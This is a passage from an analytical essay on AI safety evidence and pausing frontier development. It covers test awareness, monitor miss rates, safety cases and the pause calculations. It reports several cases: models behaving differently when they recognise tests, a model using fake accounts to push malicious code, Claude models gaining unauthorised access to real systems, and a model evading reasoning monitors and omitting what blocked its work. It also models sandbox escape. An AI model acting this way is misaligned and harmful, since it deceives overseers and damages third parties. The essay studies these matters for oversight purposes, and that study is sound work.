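Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it does not. If it recognises 20% of them, the measured rate is

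0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

Its successor has exactly the same tendencies but recognises 80% of tests:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Measured misbehaviour falls by two-thirds, but people who use the model for real work would notice no improvement. More capable models are probably better at recognising when they are being tested, so this bias could grow with each generation.

Leike considered whether test awareness explained the 2025 improvement and thought it played a fairly minor part. Anthropic estimated the effect by examining activity inside its models, and found a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. After researchers removed that data, the model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less. If awareness had been holding the misbehaviour down, reducing it should have made the scores worse. This is some of the better evidence for the optimistic view, but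 it concerns one model, and Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The UK AI Security Institute has since disagreed with the company over a related result. In one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If organisations with this much access can't agree, others won't be able to settle the question from a falling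 score alone.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error left Claude connected to real systems over the internet. A model that believed the instructions would have had no reason to avoid breaking into those systems, so these cases may overstate how badly Claude behaves when it knows that it could harm real people. They also show that a model can do real damage while wrongly believing that it is in a simulation.

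### Better audits find more

Newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in old models than the original audits did, so we can't compare scores from different years directly. In this invented example, the newer audit catches twice as much:

| | Misbehaviour found by the 2025 audit | Misbehaviour found by the 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 2% | 4% |
| 2026 model | Not tested | 3% |

The 2026 audit gave the older model a score of 4% and the newer one 3%, which is an improvement. Someone who compared each model's score at its release would instead see a rise from 2% to 3% and conclude that models had become worse. Improving audits can therefore hide real progress, and a developer who wants to demonstrate progress should run each new audit on its old models too.

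The same pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on a score's level instead of its direction. If the 2025 model's true rate was at least 4% when the audit found 2%, the 2026 model's true rate is probably above 3% as well, though nobody will know by how much until someone builds a better audit.

Companies can miss serious incidents in their own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in while preparing data for METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, the month of Leike's optimistic essay, so for seven months any count of Anthropic's serious incidents in January was too low. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found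 nothing else as serious. This larger search is much stronger evidence than the first that no other serious incidents were missed, at least among break-ins over the internet.

### What METR concluded in October

By then, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

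METR's best guess was that "low" was the right risk rating for July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards or alignment training. That should worry people who rely on test scores. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

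Reassurance based on what models cannot do lasts only until they improve enough to do it. At the pace of improvement METR found at Anthropic, a judgement based on the models' limits in July may not hold for long.

Two days after that review, METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that it ran with Redwood Research. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the test uncovered several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

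These gaps affect how much an absence of serious alerts can show. Suppose five severe cases occur, and the monitor's chance of catching each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 90%, the monitor will miss all five only one time in 100,000, so an absence of alerts would be strong evidence that there were not five. If it is 30%, the monitor will miss all five about one time in six. If the monitor has a blind spot, it will miss every case that falls within it, however many there are. OpenAI's March figures are still good evidence that its coding agents rarely misbehaved in obvious ways. Whether they also rule out rare and well-hidden misbehaviour depends on how often the monitor detects it, which nobody had independently measured when OpenAI published the figures.

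The newest results are mixed. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Its system card also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model recognises more of its tests, an unchanged score may mean that its behaviour elsewhere has become worse. OpenAI would need evidence from outside those tests to find out.

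## What would justify deployment, and does a gap in the evidence justify a pause?

A developer can justify a deployment by making a precise claim about one model and one use, listing the ways the claim could be wrong, and producing evidence against each. A developer who can't do this has a reason not to deploy the model for that use. Whether everyone should pause frontier development is a separate question, because the answer also depends on what the pause would change.

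### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

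*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence, and the arguments connecting them. To take an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its online shop's software.

1. *State the claim.* Over six months and 100,000 tasks, the chance that this version of the agent escapes its restricted environment unnoticed is below 2%.
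2. *List the ways the claim could fail.*
3. *Find evidence against each.*
4. *Combine the evidence* and compare the result with the limit.
5. *State what would void the case*, so that everyone knows when to stop relying on it.

| How the claim could fail | Evidence against it | What would void that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent often tries to escape | Logs of 30,000 supervised tasks without an attempt | A new version of the model, or a new kind of task |
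| The environment does not hold it | Outside specialists' attacks on the environment, of which 1 in 100 succeeds | A new tool or network connection |
| The monitor misses the escape | Planted escapes, of which the monitor misses 1 in 10 | Signs that the agent can evade monitors |
| The agent behaved well only because it recognised the tests | Similar behaviour in ordinary work and in tests | Signs that the agent treats the two differently |

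The first three rows give numbers that the company can combine:

expected unnoticed escapes = tasks × attempts per task × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that the monitor misses a successful escape

By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without an attempt mean that the agent could still try to escape in up to 1 task in 10,000. That gives

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.01

So the chance of an unnoticed escape is about 1%, and the claim holds.

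Incident data supply only one of these numbers, the rate of attempts. The company has to get the other two from deliberate tests, because real escapes are too rare to measure. The monitor's miss rate is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent skilful enough to beat the environment is probably also better than average at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes instead of a tenth, the chance rises to 5% and the claim fails, although the incident record looks the same.

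Incident data become useful again after deployment. The company expected at most about ten attempts in 100,000 tasks, so thirty would show that this estimate was too low. A single escape would be reason to stop and review the whole case.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a much longer case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It separates harm that travels through the company's product code from harm that arises in other ways. Its modest conclusion is that the agent is not yet safe to deploy, but that RobotCorp could make the case for deployment once it has built the specified controls and gathered the evidence. This conclusion is enough to decide whether to fund more work.

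Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. A proper safety case for AI would also cover how the developer trained the model, and the developer would update the case until it retires the model. Otherwise the safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases.

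### Thresholds, outside tests and better reports

A developer needs stronger evidence once a model crosses a capability threshold. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes such thresholds as conditional red lines, meaning that a company must have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm even if it tries. METR relied largely on this kind of argument in October when it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. Above the threshold, the developer needs evidence about the model's behaviour and safeguards instead.

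Companies write most of these thresholds themselves, in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks. A vague promise in a framework can therefore become a weak legal duty.

Outside testers reduce this problem only if someone has to act on their results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI, a US government testing body, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly objects to Amodei's comparison of METR with banking regulators, arguing that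 banks listen to their regulators because the government can punish them.

Better incident reports would include the number of tasks and the share of incidents that monitoring detects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reports 12 escape attempts in 3 million tasks with network access, and that its monitor catches 80% of planted attempts. Readers can then estimate that there were about 15 attempts, or 5 per million tasks, and compare that rate with next year's. The EU already requires some developers to collect and analyse data on AI systems in use, but Mengesha and colleagues note that its rules don't specify how to analyse the data.

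### Pausing when one model fails a test

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a scheme that links test results to a pause across the industry. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
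3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one for pausing, with more demanding and more varied tests. They describe four versions of the scheme:

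| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider the voluntary version the weakest and the shared auditor a promising compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. OpenAI's halt in August 2026 was close to the voluntary version, because the company decided for itself when to restart and no rival had to respond.

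Alaga and Schuett do not set the scheme's danger thresholds or define which models count as "similar", which determines how much of the industry has to stop. Rivals who agree to halt their products together may break competition law, though separate contracts with an auditor might avoid that. If developers use different auditors, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. The tests are also risky, because testers have to encourage the behaviour they fear. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of this kind.

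### Amodei's plan and the audit laws

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with some of the same elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess the risk each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, training and internal use, following a defined procedure.
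- *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would get roughly the access that employees have.
- *A speed limit.* A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
- *Pacing.* The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

An earlier Anthropic framework, from June, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Amodei says the federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further. Mowshowitz noted with approval that Amodei also thinks companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

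According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help improve future ones.

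Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which in the group's model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. These are median results from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that the effect of a pause depends more on which work a company stops than on how long it stops.

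The laws now in force require much less than Amodei's plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither requires regular outside audits. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law that does, but the annual audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

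Two federal proposals would go further in some respects while limiting the states. A House bill from June would require audits of the leading developers twice a year but freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

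### Could any developer meet the standard?

If nobody can meet a demanding standard, a law that requires it would in effect ban frontier AI, even though no legislature had voted for a ban. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and Anthropic gives outsiders more access than most companies do. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

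Part of the reply is that the standard should depend on the use. The company with the online shop could plausibly make its case, because its agent has a narrow job and limited access. The same model doing AI research with broad access to a developer's systems would need a much stronger case, and perhaps nobody can make one yet. If nobody can, that would be a reason to allow the first use but not the second. If a government allows the second anyway, it can at least say openly that it is accepting the risk, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for other critical software.

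The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, expected early risk management to be poorly justified and suggested that policymakers encourage companies to improve it quickly instead of waiting for it to mature. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions. This is sensible advice for harms people can recover from, but it is much less reassuring for a harm that would leave nobody able to revise the framework.

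### A failed argument for safety is not evidence of danger

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, hears the falling-rate argument and lowers the figure to 0.5%. If the argument turns out to be worthless, the figure should go back to 1% but no higher, because the listener has learned nothing new about AI. The case for a pause needs its own evidence, such as the July attack or the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

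Rising incident counts alone are not enough evidence for a pause, because growing use or better reporting can also produce them. Even a real increase in harm may need a remedy other than a pause. If criminals run more deepfake scams with models they already have, halting the training of new models will not stop the scams.

Missing evidence is informative if people have looked hard for it. A developer that has spent a year trying and failing to show that its monitor works has learned more than one that never tried. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to measure danger, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back. A gap in the evidence is a problem of risk evaluation, so a pause, which is a form of restraint, closes the gap only if people use the time to improve their measurements.

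### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a pause usually want developers to prove that AI is safe, while opponents want proof of danger before anyone restricts it. In a June essay, Amodei described why this is hard to settle. Waiting for evidence can help regulators, who often lack the information to write good rules if they act early. But a technology's harms may become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily, which is a reason to act before the evidence is available.

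Opponents of a pause often ask how anyone will know when to end it. Supporters reply that continuing raises the same question, because developers need to know that it's safe to train the next model. They are right that the same evidence, such as a safety case, could justify either ending a pause or continuing without one. If no evidence could ever justify ending a pause, none could justify continuing either.

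Pausing still limits what developers can learn, because they can study only the models they have. Continuing would show them how more capable models behave, but that knowledge would come too late if the next failure were irreversible. Supporters of a pause add that developers could resume slowly if existing models prove too weak to learn from.

A mistaken pause and a mistaken decision to continue would also do different amounts of harm, and people disagree sharply about how different. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and that the world is unlikely to forget about a technology this useful. Grace compares refusing a pause because it might never end to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never being warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance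 to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would probably destroy that momentum, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Hendrycks proposes a pause that lets companies keep selling their existing models, which would make that loss of momentum less likely.

Neither side can settle whether to pause by assigning the burden of proof to the other. Someone has to decide before either side has proof, so it makes more sense to compare the expected losses from pausing with those from deploying.

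### When a pause breaks even

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the delay. If p₀ is again the risk without a pause and p₁ the risk after one, the pause breaks even when

(p₀ − p₁) × 1,000 = 1

so p₀ − p₁ = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. A pause that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth twice what it costs. On these numbers, nobody has to believe that catastrophe is likely to support a pause.

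The ratio of 1,000 matters a lot. In Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today, a year's delay does about 2% as much harm as a catastrophe, so the ratio is 50 and a year's pause has to lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points to be justified. The ratio is far higher for anyone who also counts future generations.

The calculation changes more fundamentally if a pause might raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a pause that works lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points and a pause that backfires raises it by 0.5. The last two columns show the net value of the pause, in multiples of the cost of delay:

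| Chance that the pause backfires | Expected change in risk | Catastrophe costs 1,000 times the delay | Catastrophe costs 10,000 times the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 points | +2.0 | +29 |
| 30% | −0.06 points | −0.4 | +5 |
| 40% | +0.02 points | −1.2 | −3 |

At the original ratio, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it backfires is below 25%. Higher stakes make the pause worthwhile in the second row, because it still lowers the risk on average. In the third row, the pause raises the average risk, so higher stakes make it a worse choice. The enormous harm a catastrophe would do is therefore an argument for a pause only if the pause lowers the risk on average.

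The designers of a pause can reduce the chance that it backfires. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capability research and resume if its rivals don't follow. Meanwhile, its staff would work on alignment and products. The company would lose part of its lead, but only for a limited time. Irving also disputes Scott Alexander's view that it is always easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to get them to pause. A conditional agreement requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do.

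### Steps short of a full pause

| Step | The gap it suits | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on one use | One dangerous ability, such as hacking | Other harms, and often internal use |
| Staged release | Frequent harms from which people can recover | Disasters that need to happen only once |
| Waiting period before a model helps with AI research | Faults that a model might pass to its successors | Harm after the wait, or from other uses |
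| Cap on computing power for capability research | Research that outruns testing | Dangers in models that already exist |
| Full pause on frontier training | Dangers that any more capable model might have | Existing models, and developers outside the pause |

Staged release works well for common failures. If customers give a model 10 million tasks a day and one task in a million causes serious harm, a full release causes about ten cases on the first day. A release to 1% of customers causes about one case every ten days, so the developer can find the fault with much less harm. But a small release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

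A cap on research computing comes closer to a pause. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. They also want companies to move much of that computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent a takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

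Some risk reduction may be possible without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which developers take computing power from customers and spend it on safety research early. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. These figures are not forecasts, because the starting probabilities and the effectiveness of safety research are assumptions. But if developers could get most of the benefit by moving computing power to safety research, supporters of a full pause should count only the further reduction in risk that the pause adds. Even half a percentage point could be worthwhile, since it is five times the break-even figure in the first example.

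The response to a gap in the evidence should depend on which evidence is missing. If a developer can show that its model is safe to use for translation but not for hacking, limiting its use for hacking is enough. If nobody can show that the next model will stay under control during training, limiting what customers can do with it doesn't help, and the remaining options are to slow the training, stop it or knowingly accept the risk.

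### How a pause should end

A pause is easier to defend if everyone knows in advance what would end it. "Until AI is safe" is too vague for an auditor to check. For a pause that developers use to improve their monitoring, one condition might be that the monitor catches 59 planted escapes in a row. If it caught only 95% of such escapes, it would manage this about 5% of the time:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

So a perfect score would be good evidence that the monitor catches more than 95% of escapes like the planted ones. An outside team would have to design the planted escapes and include new kinds that the developer had not trained the monitor to catch.

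Someone independent should decide whether the developer has met the conditions. Anthropic says it will extend its own training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision to the company with the most to gain from restarting. A shared auditor or a regulator would have less reason to be lenient, but it would need enough staff to do the work.

The rule also has to specify what happens if the deadline arrives and the evidence is still unclear. If work resumes automatically, as under the CAISI proposal, the regulator has to prove danger before the deadline. If the pause continues automatically, the developer has to prove safety, and the pause may never end. A government could choose a different default for each gap in the evidence. It might let a pause on one use expire unless a regulator published specific reasons to renew it, but keep a pause on self-improving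 AI in place until developers had shown that it is safe.
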